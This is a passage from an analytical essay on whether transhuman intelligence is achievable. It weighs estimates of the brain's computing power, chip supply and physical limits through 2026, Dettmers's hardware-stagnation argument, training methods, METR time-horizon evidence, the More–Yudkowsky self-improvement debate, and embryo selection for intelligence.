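The roboticist Hans Moravec started instead from the retina, light-sensitive nervous tissue at the back of the eye whose work engineers could already imitate. In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), he estimated that the retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot-vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take about a billion instructions per second. The brain is roughly 100,000 times as large, so matching all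 of it would take about 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Carlsmith gave this kind of estimate less weight, because the rest of the brain may not work like the retina and because later models of retinal neurons imply higher numbers.

Bostrom took Moravec's figure as a lower bound and his own as an upper one. He predicted that computers would reach the lower bound between 2004 and 2008 and the upper bound between 2015 and 2024. The fastest supercomputers passed 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in 2005 and 10¹⁷ by 2018, so he was right about both. Human-level AI did not arrive at either point, which suggests that more than hardware was missing.

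Energy gives an upper bound. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information at temperature T costs at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At body temperature, about 310 degrees above absolute zero, this is

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.69 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

On 20 watts, the brain can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If each FLOP in a good model of the brain corresponds to at least one bit that the brain erases, the model needs no more than 7 × 10²¹ FLOP per second. The bound depends on that assumption, and Carlsmith didn't consider the argument conclusive, but he thought the true requirement was unlikely to exceed the bound.

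A computer has to store and move information as well as do arithmetic. *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, by the research group AI Impacts, compared brains with computers by how often signals pass along the links of a network. It placed the brain between one and thirty times the level of the best supercomputer of the time. Storage can be the tighter limit. Carlsmith reports that Eugene Izhikevich, who simulated a network on the scale of the brain, had no room for the 10,000 terabytes of synaptic strengths and had to regenerate the connections at every step.

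These figures are amounts that would probably be enough, but none is a minimum, since a good program might do the brain's work in a different way and with less computation, as a pocket calculator does with long division. The figures could also be too low. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated 1970s microprocessor, in which they could observe every signal, and the methods failed to show how it processes information. Neuroscientists who use such methods on brains could be missing something that takes a lot of computation.

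### Running a mind and training one

The brain estimates are for running a mind that already exists. Creating one by machine learning takes far more computation, because the program has to run over and over while an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers. Carlsmith cites an image-recognition network that used about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times as much. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, played about five million games in training.

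Nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a transhuman mind. A brain that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 years, which would be enough for a machine that learned as efficiently as a person. But evolution has already structured a newborn's brain. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated in 2020 that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history together performed about 10⁴¹ FLOP. The effort required in the threshold test is therefore uncertain by a factor of 10¹⁷.

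The high figure is surely too high, because evolution works without foresight and almost all of that computation went into keeping animals alive. The low figure is probably too low for present methods, since language models are trained on far more text than a person could read in a lifetime. Yudkowsky's guesses in 1998 covered a narrower range. He thought a crude seed AI might need a hundred times the brain's computing power, or only a tenth of it if programmers proved more efficient than the process that wires the brain.

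Training takes so much computation that anyone with enough hardware to do it can also run many copies of the result. A computer that performs 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days sustains about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. If the finished mind needs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second to run at human speed, the same computer can run about 60,000 copies at once.

### What exists in 2026

Nvidia's H100, a chip released in 2022 at about $34,000, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at its peak with 16-bit numbers. At its peak, a single chip therefore matches Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so they run below their peak. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* gives a rule of thumb that an H100 working at 40 percent of its peak performs 10²¹ FLOP a month, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ a second. Later chips are faster. Google's TPUv7, for example, performs about 2.3 times as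 many operations per second as an H100.

In *AI Chip Sales*, the research organisation Epoch AI counts the world's AI chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. Companies rarely disclose their sales, so most of the estimates could be off by about half in either direction. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI estimates that 16 million of them were in operation. Quarterly sales have since grown at a rate of about 2.5 times a year. If that rate holds through 2026, the total sold will reach about 50 million by the end of the year.

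The 16 million that were already running are enough for a comparison with the brain. At 40 percent of peak they perform

16,000,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 6.4 × 10²¹ FLOP per second.

Dividing this by the estimates for one brain gives the number of human-speed minds that these chips could run, if someone had the software.

| FLOP per second for one mind | H100s for one mind | Minds on the chips running at the end of 2025 |
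|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | a fraction of one | 640 million |
| 10¹⁵ | 2 or 3 | 6.4 million |
| 10¹⁷ | 250 | 64,000 |
| 10²¹ | 2.5 million | 6 |

The last row shows how much depends on the estimate of the computing a mind needs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025 at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, the most of any AI developer. If a mind needs 10²¹ FLOP per second, OpenAI could not have run one at full speed.

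A program that stored one byte for each synapse would also need 100 to 1,000 terabytes of memory. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so holding one such mind would take 1,250 to 12,500 chips. Those chips could then run many copies of it, because copies can share most of what they store. Even at 12,500 chips each, the world's stock could hold more than a thousand different minds.

The largest training run in Epoch AI's list of key findings is that of Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 500 times the computation in 30 years of human life, on Carlsmith's central estimate. Developers have probably done larger training runs since, because the computation in the biggest runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. All the chips running at the end of 2025 could together perform about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in a year, 400 times as much as Grok 4's training took.

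### Factories, memory and power

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (August 2024), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by the end of the decade. That would be about 10,000 times the size of the run that produced GPT-4. Electric power was the tightest limit they found. The supply of chips would have allowed a run more than four times as large.

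At fivefold growth a year, training runs would reach that size in 2029, less than four years after Grok 4. But about a third of the growth since 2018 came from running the same chips for longer. Developers can't extend training runs forever, and Epoch AI suggests that growth could slow after 2027 unless they add chips faster.

Making more AI chips depends on a few companies. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all leading AI chips. It etches them with machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can make. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make most of the fast memory that sits beside the processor. In late 2025 this memory was perhaps the tightest constraint on production, and a Micron executive called the gap between supply and demand the worst in 25 years in the industry. The same companies supply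 memory for phones and cars, so prices rose there too.

A new chip factory takes several years to build, and TSMC is building them in Arizona, Japan and Germany. China's Huawei makes AI chips through a separate supply chain, but on a much smaller scale. Its data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

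The chips then need electricity. A chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, and the servers and cooling around it roughly double that. By late 2025 the world's AI data centres could draw tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State's peak demand. OpenAI's share rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 two years later. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected that, if past growth continued, the leading machine in June 2030 would contain 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts. Few places have that much power to spare. In 2025, buyers of large gas turbines faced years-long waits, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had chips it couldn't plug in because it lacked buildings with power.

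These shortages have slowed growth but not stopped it. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing capacity chipmakers added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, which has just begun to ship. Growth at single sites has been faster, with the record for the largest data centre doubling every seven months since August 2024.

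Suppose growth stopped and factories kept making chips at their 2025 rate, about 12 million H100-equivalents a year. If chips last five years, the stock would level off at around 60 million, nearly four times the number running at the end of 2025. Those chips would perform about 8 × 10²⁹ FLOP a year for as long as people replaced them. A cap on production therefore limits how many chips can run at once, but the total computation performed keeps growing. The cap could block a mind that needed more chips at one time than it allows, but would only delay one that needed a very long training run.

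### What physics allows

For decades, engineers improved chips by shrinking transistors, the switches that carry out the arithmetic. Until about 2005, smaller transistors also ran at lower voltages, so chips could get faster without overheating. Voltages have fallen little since then, and most processors still run at a few billion cycles a second. Shrinking is also nearing its limit. Atoms in silicon lie about a quarter of a nanometre apart, the thinnest parts of a transistor measure only a few nanometres, and electrons leak through thinner barriers. Designers have turned to specialised circuits, numbers with fewer digits, larger chips and stacked layers.

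In a conference talk, Vinge (2005) included a levelling-off of hardware among his scenarios. He thought that some kinds of hardware would keep improving after others stopped, especially simple, large structures such as memory and signal-processing circuits. AI chips partly support this view. They consist largely of many copies of the same simple arithmetic unit and have kept improving faster than ordinary processors, though memory has lagged behind.

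In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated how much more energy-efficient chips can become with CMOS, the circuit technology that nearly all chips use. They added up the energy a chip loses in switching transistors, sending signals along wires and leakage. Their central estimate of the limit was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of chips at the time. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that energy efficiency had risen by about a third a year. At that rate, a 200-fold improvement would take about 18 years, until the early 2040s.

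At that limit, a 20-watt device would perform about 10¹⁷ operations per second. This equals the top of Carlsmith's plausible range, although an operation on 4-bit numbers involves less computation than one on 16-bit numbers. Current silicon technology might therefore be able to match even the brain's energy efficiency, which is much harder than matching its performance.

Landauer's bound applies to any technology that erases information. A 20-watt machine at room temperature faces almost the same ceiling as the brain, about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. Real circuits can't get close to it. Suppose that each FLOP erases 1,000 bits along the way, and that each erasure takes 100 times the minimum energy so that heat doesn't cause errors. The machine would then perform

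7 × 10²¹ ÷ (1,000 × 100) = 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second,

which is 70 times Carlsmith's central estimate. In principle, circuits that run their steps reversibly could avoid most erasures and do better still, but nobody has built a practical one at scale.

A machine can also use far more power than the brain's 20 watts. A one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains, so its chips can be thousands of times less efficient than neurons and still perform far more computation than one brain.

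The speed of thought is more tightly limited than the total amount of computation. Neurons respond to one another in about a thousandth of a second, while a message between chips takes at least about a millionth of a second. A mind spread over many chips that exchange messages at every step could therefore think perhaps a thousand times faster than a person. Vinge's example of a mind that thinks a million times faster would allow only a nanosecond for each step. Light travels 30 centimetres in that time, so the mind's parts would have to fit into a smaller space than that. Chalmers's example of a Manhattan Project completed in one second would leave time for light to travel about two millimetres per step. Physics probably rules out that example for anything that works like a brain, but the more modest example of a few hundred scientists working at a thousand times human speed is near the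 limit of what existing chips allow.

### Dettmers's argument that hardware has run out

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), the computer scientist Tim Dettmers argued that digital computing has nearly reached its physical limits and that general AI will therefore never arrive. He is an expert on running AI models efficiently and does not doubt their usefulness. In January 2026, he advised people to let AI agents write more than 90 percent of their code and text.

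Dettmers says the resources needed to move data grow with the square of the distance, so the larger memories on a chip are slower than the small ones next to the arithmetic circuits, even though they use the same technology. As transistors shrink, arithmetic needs fewer resources and memory accounts for a larger share of them, so memory now takes up most of a chip's area. He writes that designers could easily put 10¹⁹ FLOP per second on one chip but couldn't supply it with data.

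He then argues that steady progress in any field needs exponentially growing resources. For years, better chips supplied that growth, so AI developers made steady gains with roughly steady spending. By his account, chips' performance per cost stopped improving around 2018. Manufacturers have since relied on one-time improvements, such as faster memory, circuits specialised for AI and numbers stored in fewer bits, and he thinks they have used these up. He says better ways of connecting chips within a rack will run out in 2026 or 2027. After that, developers will have to pay exponentially rising costs, which leaves "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling".

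Price data contradict his date of 2018. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, and that Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips continue the trend. But the same analysis supports his point about shorter number formats, which have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4 and can shrink little or no further. Because this shrinking contributed to past gains, future gains may come more slowly.

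The latest figures on moving data favour Dettmers's critics. By an Epoch AI measure that includes memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for plain 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. The part of the system that Dettmers regards as the bottleneck therefore improved faster than arithmetic did. He did expect such gains to continue until 2026 or 2027, so his forecast could still prove right.

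Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level chip software at Together AI, replied within days. In Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he pointed out that leading training runs use only about 20 percent of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and that chips running finished models often use less than a tenth. Better software could recover some of the rest. Full use in training would bring a fivefold gain, and switching to 4-bit numbers might double that, giving the tenfold improvement Fu foresees. However, no one will reach full use, and developers can make this improvement only once, like those on Dettmers's list. Fu also said that models lag behind hardware, because developers had trained the models of 2025 on older and smaller groups of chips.

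Dettmers had predicted a limit to hardware progress before. Dettmers (2015) discussed the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast that computers would match the brain's power by 2020 and that human-level AI would follow by 2030. Dettmers put the brain at about 10²¹ FLOP per second, far above Kurzweil's estimate, and concluded that the singularity was nowhere near. In a comment that a reader quotes in the discussion of *Comments on "The Singularity is Nowhere Near"*, he expected chips to reach hard physical limits "within a couple of years" and to fall far short of the brain. A commenter replied that people had often wrongly predicted the end of progress in chips. More important for the thesis, the commenter added that chips can keep getting cheaper after they stop getting better, because manufacturers go on learning to make the same design at lower cost.

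Dettmers also holds that silicon can't match the brain's density of computation at 20 watts. He wrote in an online comment that such a structure would overheat, and that nobody could manufacture it even with perfect cooling. He may be right, but a machine doesn't need that density because it can fill a building. His 2025 essay adds that the mother's energy supply keeps human brains from growing any larger, and that computers are close to the same limits. But nothing comparable restricts the energy supply of a data centre.

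He gives reasons to think that hardware progress will slow or stop, but none to think that it will stop below the human level. He doesn't estimate how much computing a human-level mind needs. His conclusion also depends on defining general AI broadly enough to include physical work, which he doubts robots will learn cheaply. Transhuman intelligence, as defined here, only has to excel at intellectual work. The proofs of autumn 2026 came within the one or two years of progress that he allowed, so they don't contradict his timetable, but they raise the level at which progress would stop if he is right.

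### Below the human level or above it

If running a human-level mind takes 10²¹ FLOP per second, a figure Carlsmith thought less than 10 percent likely to be too low, and chips never improve on the H100, one mind would need about 2.5 million chips. They would cost $85 billion at $34,000 each and, with their servers and cooling, draw about 3.5 gigawatts. Both figures are less than half of what *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projected for the leading machine of 2030. Even on these pessimistic assumptions, hardware limits allow more computation than a human-level mind needs, and on Carlsmith's central estimate they allow millions of times more.

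The computation needed for training is less certain. If the only way to create a transhuman mind were to repeat evolution's 10⁴¹ FLOP, the chips running at the end of 2025 would take about 500 billion years. A million times as many chips would still take 500,000 years, so hardware would block this route on any plausible economic course. But Grok 4, which can hold a conversation and write programs, was trained with 200 trillion times less computation, and other language models have since solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics. Some learning methods are therefore far more efficient than evolution. No one knows how much computation they would need to reach the same level in most other intellectual work, and the amount depends more on the methods than on the chips.

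## Software: whether the methods are known

A data centre with enough computing power for a human-level mind can't produce one until someone knows what program to run on it. Yudkowsky called this objection "the usual skepticism" in 1998, when nobody had a convincing answer. A contributor to the discussion that Hanson collected that year warned that if engineers could model only an insect's intelligence, a million times more speed and memory would give them "a lot of very fast insects". Bostrom was more hopeful, guessing that programmers might need as little as a few years once the hardware was adequate. Supercomputers had passed his upper estimate of the brain's computing power by 2018, so the wait has already lasted at least eight years.

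### More, Yudkowsky and the step beyond the human level

Unlike most skeptics, Max More was sure that people would build human-level AI, but he questioned whether it would then make rapid progress towards something smarter. He pointed out that human researchers already have human-level intelligence and had not built anything smarter. A machine might think faster than any one of them, but a large community of researchers can also get a lot of thinking done by dividing the work. More concluded that speed would make little difference without better ideas about what intelligence is.

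Yudkowsky replied in terms of three quantities. Power is the computing available to a program, efficiency is how much intelligence the program gets from a given amount of power, and intelligence includes the program's ability to improve its own code. A gain in intelligence therefore raises efficiency, which raises intelligence again. In a simple version of this loop, each gain is k times the previous one. If k is below 1, the gains shrink and intelligence levels off, as in Chalmers's example, where k is one half. If k is 1 or more, the gains continue until something else, such as the hardware, limits them.

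Yudkowsky expected k to stay low until the program understood its own architecture, and then to rise sharply. He cited as a precedent Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that achieved promising results in fields from games to chip design. Yudkowsky thought Eurisko stopped making progress because it could not program itself for a new field.

He also made a stronger case for More's view than More had. All humans have roughly the same intelligence, which might mean that any mind gets stuck near that level, so it was reasonable to guess that machines would stop at "the same place as all the other sentients". He answered that human brains are wired by a much simpler process under genetic control, not by the people who have them, and that the limits of that process reveal little about where a program that rewrites itself would stop. He added that a human-level machine would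 keep the ordinary advantages of a computer. He imagined the chess champion Garry Kasparov combined with the chess computer Deep Blue, able to wonder about a move and have a million positions examined in a fraction of a second.

Even so, Yudkowsky repeated that More "could be right". This concession does little to weaken the thesis, because More described only a delay, in which the step beyond the human level might take decades or even centuries. Both men also assumed a human-level program, which neither knew how to write.

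### Dates set before there was a method

Vinge forecast that the singularity would arrive between 2005 and 2030, based largely on the steady improvement of hardware. He acknowledged a complaint by the writer Charles Platt that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. Vinge (2010) kept the same dates in *The Technological Singularity*. The forecast's 25-year range makes it hard to get wrong, and it has not yet failed because four years remain.

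Yudkowsky's dates of 2005 and 2010 were deadlines. He wrote in his plan that 2010 was not the most likely date, but that he wanted to finish before nanotechnology could destroy humanity. He thought he would have a reasonable chance of meeting the 2005 deadline with a hundred million dollars a year, which nobody gave him. Missing the deadlines is therefore weak evidence about how hard the problem is.

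His actual forecast is better evidence. He says his real guess was 2008 to 2015, which was wrong. In a mailing-list post that appears to be his, *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, he wrote that 2025 seemed "ridiculously far beyond the point of expected Singularity". He has since disowned everything he wrote up to 2001. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, which was set up to carry out his plan, later collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive, going back to the 1950s, and the experts' dates varied widely.

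Yudkowsky was also wrong about the method. His plan called for a huge amount of original programming, and he rejected the idea that a mind could come from "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware", a phrase that fairly describes how developers now build AI.

### How developers make current systems

Developers start with a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, and a vast collection of text cut into short pieces called tokens. At each point in the text, the network gives every possible next token a probability. Training adjusts the numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. It does this by reducing a penalty, usually −ln p, where p is that probability. The penalty is 2.3 when p is 0.1 and 0.7 when p is 0.5. Learning grammar reduces the penalty at first, but reducing it further takes facts and some reasoning, because the next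 token may be the answer to a question. Developers then train the network on examples of helpful answers and on people's ratings of its own answers.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that has to pass tests, and training makes the successful attempts more likely to recur. The Chinese company DeepSeek described one version in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each problem the model writes a group of answers, and each answer earns a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The weight of an answer in training is

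(its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If 4 answers out of 16 are right, each right answer gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing, so the problems must be hard but sometimes solvable. DeepSeek used this method, without human demonstrations, to raise one model's score on the AIME, a competition for strong American school pupils, from 16 percent to 71 percent.

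Developers can also spend more computation when the model answers. It can write out a long chain of reasoning first, or try the same problem many times. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, 500 independent attempts give a 99 percent chance of at least one success. Developers also run models as agents that use tools such as search engines and code editors. In a team, one agent can divide up a job, others can do the parts, and others can check the results.

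None of these steps requires anyone to understand how the finished model thinks, or the model to understand its own architecture. So the obstacle Yudkowsky thought most important has not stopped progress so far.

### Getting past the human data

A model that learns by predicting what people write can do somewhat better than the typical person it learns from, because different people make different mistakes and choosing the most probable continuation filters some of them out. In *Transcendence* (2024), Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a model on chess games between players rated no higher than 1,000, and it played at about 1,500. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 showed no such gain, probably because better players' mistakes vary less. These results give little reason to expect a model trained this way to surpass the best people it learns from.

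Reinforcement learning can go further, because a reliable check provides information that doesn't depend on what people have written. AlphaGo Zero surpassed every human player without studying any human games, since the rules of Go determine who has won. Proof checkers such as Lean provide such a check in mathematics.

Yang Yue and colleagues disputed how much reinforcement learning adds in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The later versions did better when given one attempt per problem, but the original models solved more problems when given many. Reinforcement learning seemed to make models more reliable within their existing range without widening it. Those experiments used small models and little reinforcement learning by the standards of 2026. Even if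 the finding holds for larger models, a model's range can extend beyond its data, since there was no written proof of the Riemann hypothesis for Claude to copy.

The quality of the check matters more. Suppose that one attempt in 1,000 is right and that the checker wrongly accepts one in 100 of the others. Among the accepted answers, the share that is right is

0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 9 percent,

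so training on them would mostly reinforce mistakes. Lean accepts practically no false proofs, but people who judge business plans or research proposals are wrong far more often than one time in 100, and they may have to wait years to find out. Developers therefore have a method for exceeding human data where checking is cheap and reliable. They have nothing as good for the rest of intellectual work.

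### What models can do outside mathematics

The best evidence on long tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The philosopher Dan Williams writes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) that the horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024.

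Forecasters have recently tended to underestimate AI capabilities. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR already estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, up from about five for the previous version. The estimate was rough, with a range from 5 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. Of the 19 tasks expected to take a person more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time but only four reliably.

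Some of this speed may be temporary. A post on the forum LessWrong, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, predicted early in 2026 that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing. If reinforcement learning uses 1 percent of a developer's computing, the developer can expand it fiftyfold by increasing its total computing by about half. Once reinforcement learning uses half, it can't grow much faster than the total.

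Results on real work are much weaker than the benchmarks suggest. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46 percent of research tasks that take people two to four hours. They succeed at 79 percent of checks on training runs but only 25 percent of complex coding tasks for running finished models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared company data with projections from benchmarks. For September, the projections implied that the best models could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80 percent reliability. That was 133 times OpenAI's own estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

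If an agent had an independent 80 percent chance of getting each of the ten 12-minute parts of a two-hour task right, it would complete the whole task only 11 percent of the time. The actual rate of 46 percent on tasks at least that long suggests that failures are not independent. Agents may correct many of their own mistakes, or they may reliably complete some kinds of task and never complete others. METR found the second pattern in GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third, where more attempts would not help.

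Naam also answers critics of the comparison. One of their objections is that real work includes jobs nobody could finish as described, which lower the success rate without showing any weakness in the agent. Such jobs could explain part of the gap, but probably not a factor of more than a hundred.

Code can also pass every test and still be unfit to use. In 2025 METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from real software projects. Its code passed the automatic tests on 38 percent of them, but none of it could be merged unchanged, because of faults such as missing documentation and poor test coverage. Models have improved a lot since then, so the failure rate is out of date, but the experiment shows why automatic tests overstate how useful code is.

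Medical diagnosis is easier to check, since doctors eventually confirm what was wrong with many patients. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft tested a system on 304 difficult published cases in which it had to ask questions and order tests. It diagnosed up to 85.5 percent of them correctly, while experienced doctors averaged 20 percent on a sample of the cases. The doctors could not look anything up or consult colleagues, but that handicap alone probably doesn't explain a gap of 65 points.

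Models do worst on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task has the kind of automatic check that reinforcement learning relies on.

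AI has also advanced more slowly in physical work than in work with text. The web holds trillions of words, but no comparable record exists of what hands feel and do. Driving is the main success, and by late 2025 Waymo's driverless taxis were giving hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week. That year the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot that could tidy kitchens in homes it had never been in, though it often made mistakes. Slower progress in physical work matters for transhuman intelligence mainly in sciences that depend on laboratory work.

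Learning on the job is a more serious gap. An employee who has spent a year on a project knows its history, its unwritten rules and what has already failed. A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so the model has to get such knowledge from notes and documents each time it starts. METR's benchmark largely avoids this problem because its tasks need no background, which is why METR compares the models with new employees or outside contractors. Longer inputs and better notes help, but a written record of experience doesn't give the reader the skill, just as reading a full account of someone's violin lessons doesn't teach you to play.

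Gaps have closed fastest where success can be tested. Reliability on real work is also improving, but Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than projected. There is less sign of progress on judgement when the result can't be tested, or on lasting learning from experience.

### Scale or a missing idea

On one reading of this evidence, only scale and engineering remain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, draws on a METR investigation of AI-assisted research at Anthropic and sees no clear bottlenecks ahead. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached an earlier goal, an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction. People at OpenAI still choose the priorities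 and judge which results to pursue.

Others think something basic is missing. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in November 2025 that models generalise far worse than people do and that the field needed new research more than larger scale. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has long argued that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence because they lack a model of the physical world. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that the missing part was continual learning, the ability to keep improving through work. In a survey published that year by the AI society AAAI, 76 percent of the 475 respondents thought scaling current methods was unlikely to produce general AI.

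All of these statements came before the proofs of autumn 2026, which are hard to reconcile with a low limit on reasoning. But the proofs are little evidence about judgement or learning on the job, where Sutskever and Patel would predict weaknesses.

The difference between engineering and a new idea is also less sharp than the debate implies. In 2023, language models lacked a good way to work through long problems, and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks supplied one within about two years. Something similar could happen with learning on the job, although nobody can predict when.

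In the threshold test, a missing idea makes the required effort R larger and more uncertain, but R stays finite as long as people can find the idea. Finding it depends partly on luck. If researchers have a 2 percent chance of success each year, the chance that they still lack the idea after a century is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 percent, and it keeps falling towards zero. If research instead shrinks by 2 percent a year, and the yearly chance shrinks with it, the chances for all future years add up to only 1, which leaves a probability of about 37 percent that nobody ever finds the idea. A missing idea therefore only causes a delay if research continues at a steady level, but it could block this route if research declines for ever.

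The route would also be blocked if humans could never discover the idea it needs. The brain is evidence against this for the abilities that models now lack, because it is a physical system that can have sound judgement and learn from experience, and researchers can take it apart and study it. They may not need to understand it fully if they can copy a brain or improve one that already works.

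## Biological routes: genetic selection, brain implants and brain emulation

Copying or improving a brain would avoid having to invent a mind from nothing. Doctors could select embryos with favourable genes, surgeons could connect brains to electronics, and engineers could scan a brain and run the result as a program. Yudkowsky thought AI would be easier to develop than enhanced human intelligence, and progress since then supports him. But a singularity is impossible only if every route fails, so if AI fails, success by any one of the biological routes would be enough.

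### Several routes and shared causes of failure

If the routes fail independently, with probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, the chance that all of them fail is

q₁ × q₂ × q₃ × …

Suppose that AI, genetic selection, implants and emulation each have an independent 50 percent chance of never working. The chance that none of them ever works is then 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent.

Real routes aren't independent. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of a depression so long that it ends work on all four, and that each route's overall chance of failure is still 50 percent. Without the depression, each must then fail with probability 0.375, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5. The chance that all four fail becomes

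0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375⁴ ≈ 0.22,

more than three times as high as before. Adding more routes can never bring it below 20 percent if the depression would end those too.

Other causes, such as disasters and deliberate prevention, could also stop several routes at once. Chalmers admits in a footnote that a shortage of resources is harder to classify. It could keep people from using an ability they have, or it could mean that they never had the ability. The thesis depends on how much each route needs and which needs it shares with the others. AI and emulation both need large numbers of advanced chips. Genetic selection needs very few, so it adds the most to the argument from several routes.

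### Choosing among embryos

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos, and a couple may get as many as ten, according to *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*. Clinics have long tested embryos for chromosome faults and single-gene diseases. Intelligence is harder to predict because it depends on thousands of DNA variants, each with a tiny effect. A polygenic score adds these effects up:

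score = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + …

Here x is the number of copies of a variant that the embryo carries (0, 1 or 2), and b is the variant's effect, which researchers estimate by comparing the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people.

IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, so about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. If a score accounts for a share R² of the variation in IQ, its predictions have a standard deviation of 15R points across the population. Siblings differ less than strangers do, with only half the genetic variance, so among embryos from one couple the figure is 15R/√2. The best of n random draws from a bell curve lies, on average, eₙ standard deviations above the mean, and e₁₀ is 1.54. The expected gain over a randomly chosen embryo is therefore

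eₙ × 15R ÷ √2,

which for ten embryos comes to about 16.3R points.

Even a perfect genetic predictor, which included the effect of every variant, couldn't account for upbringing or luck. If genes account for half the variation in IQ, its R² would be 0.5, and selecting the best of ten embryos would gain 11.5 points. Shulman and Bostrom calculated this figure in 2014, in the first detailed analysis of the subject. They estimated gains of about 4 points for the best of two embryos, 19 for the best of a hundred and 24 for the best of a thousand, so each extra embryo soon adds very little.

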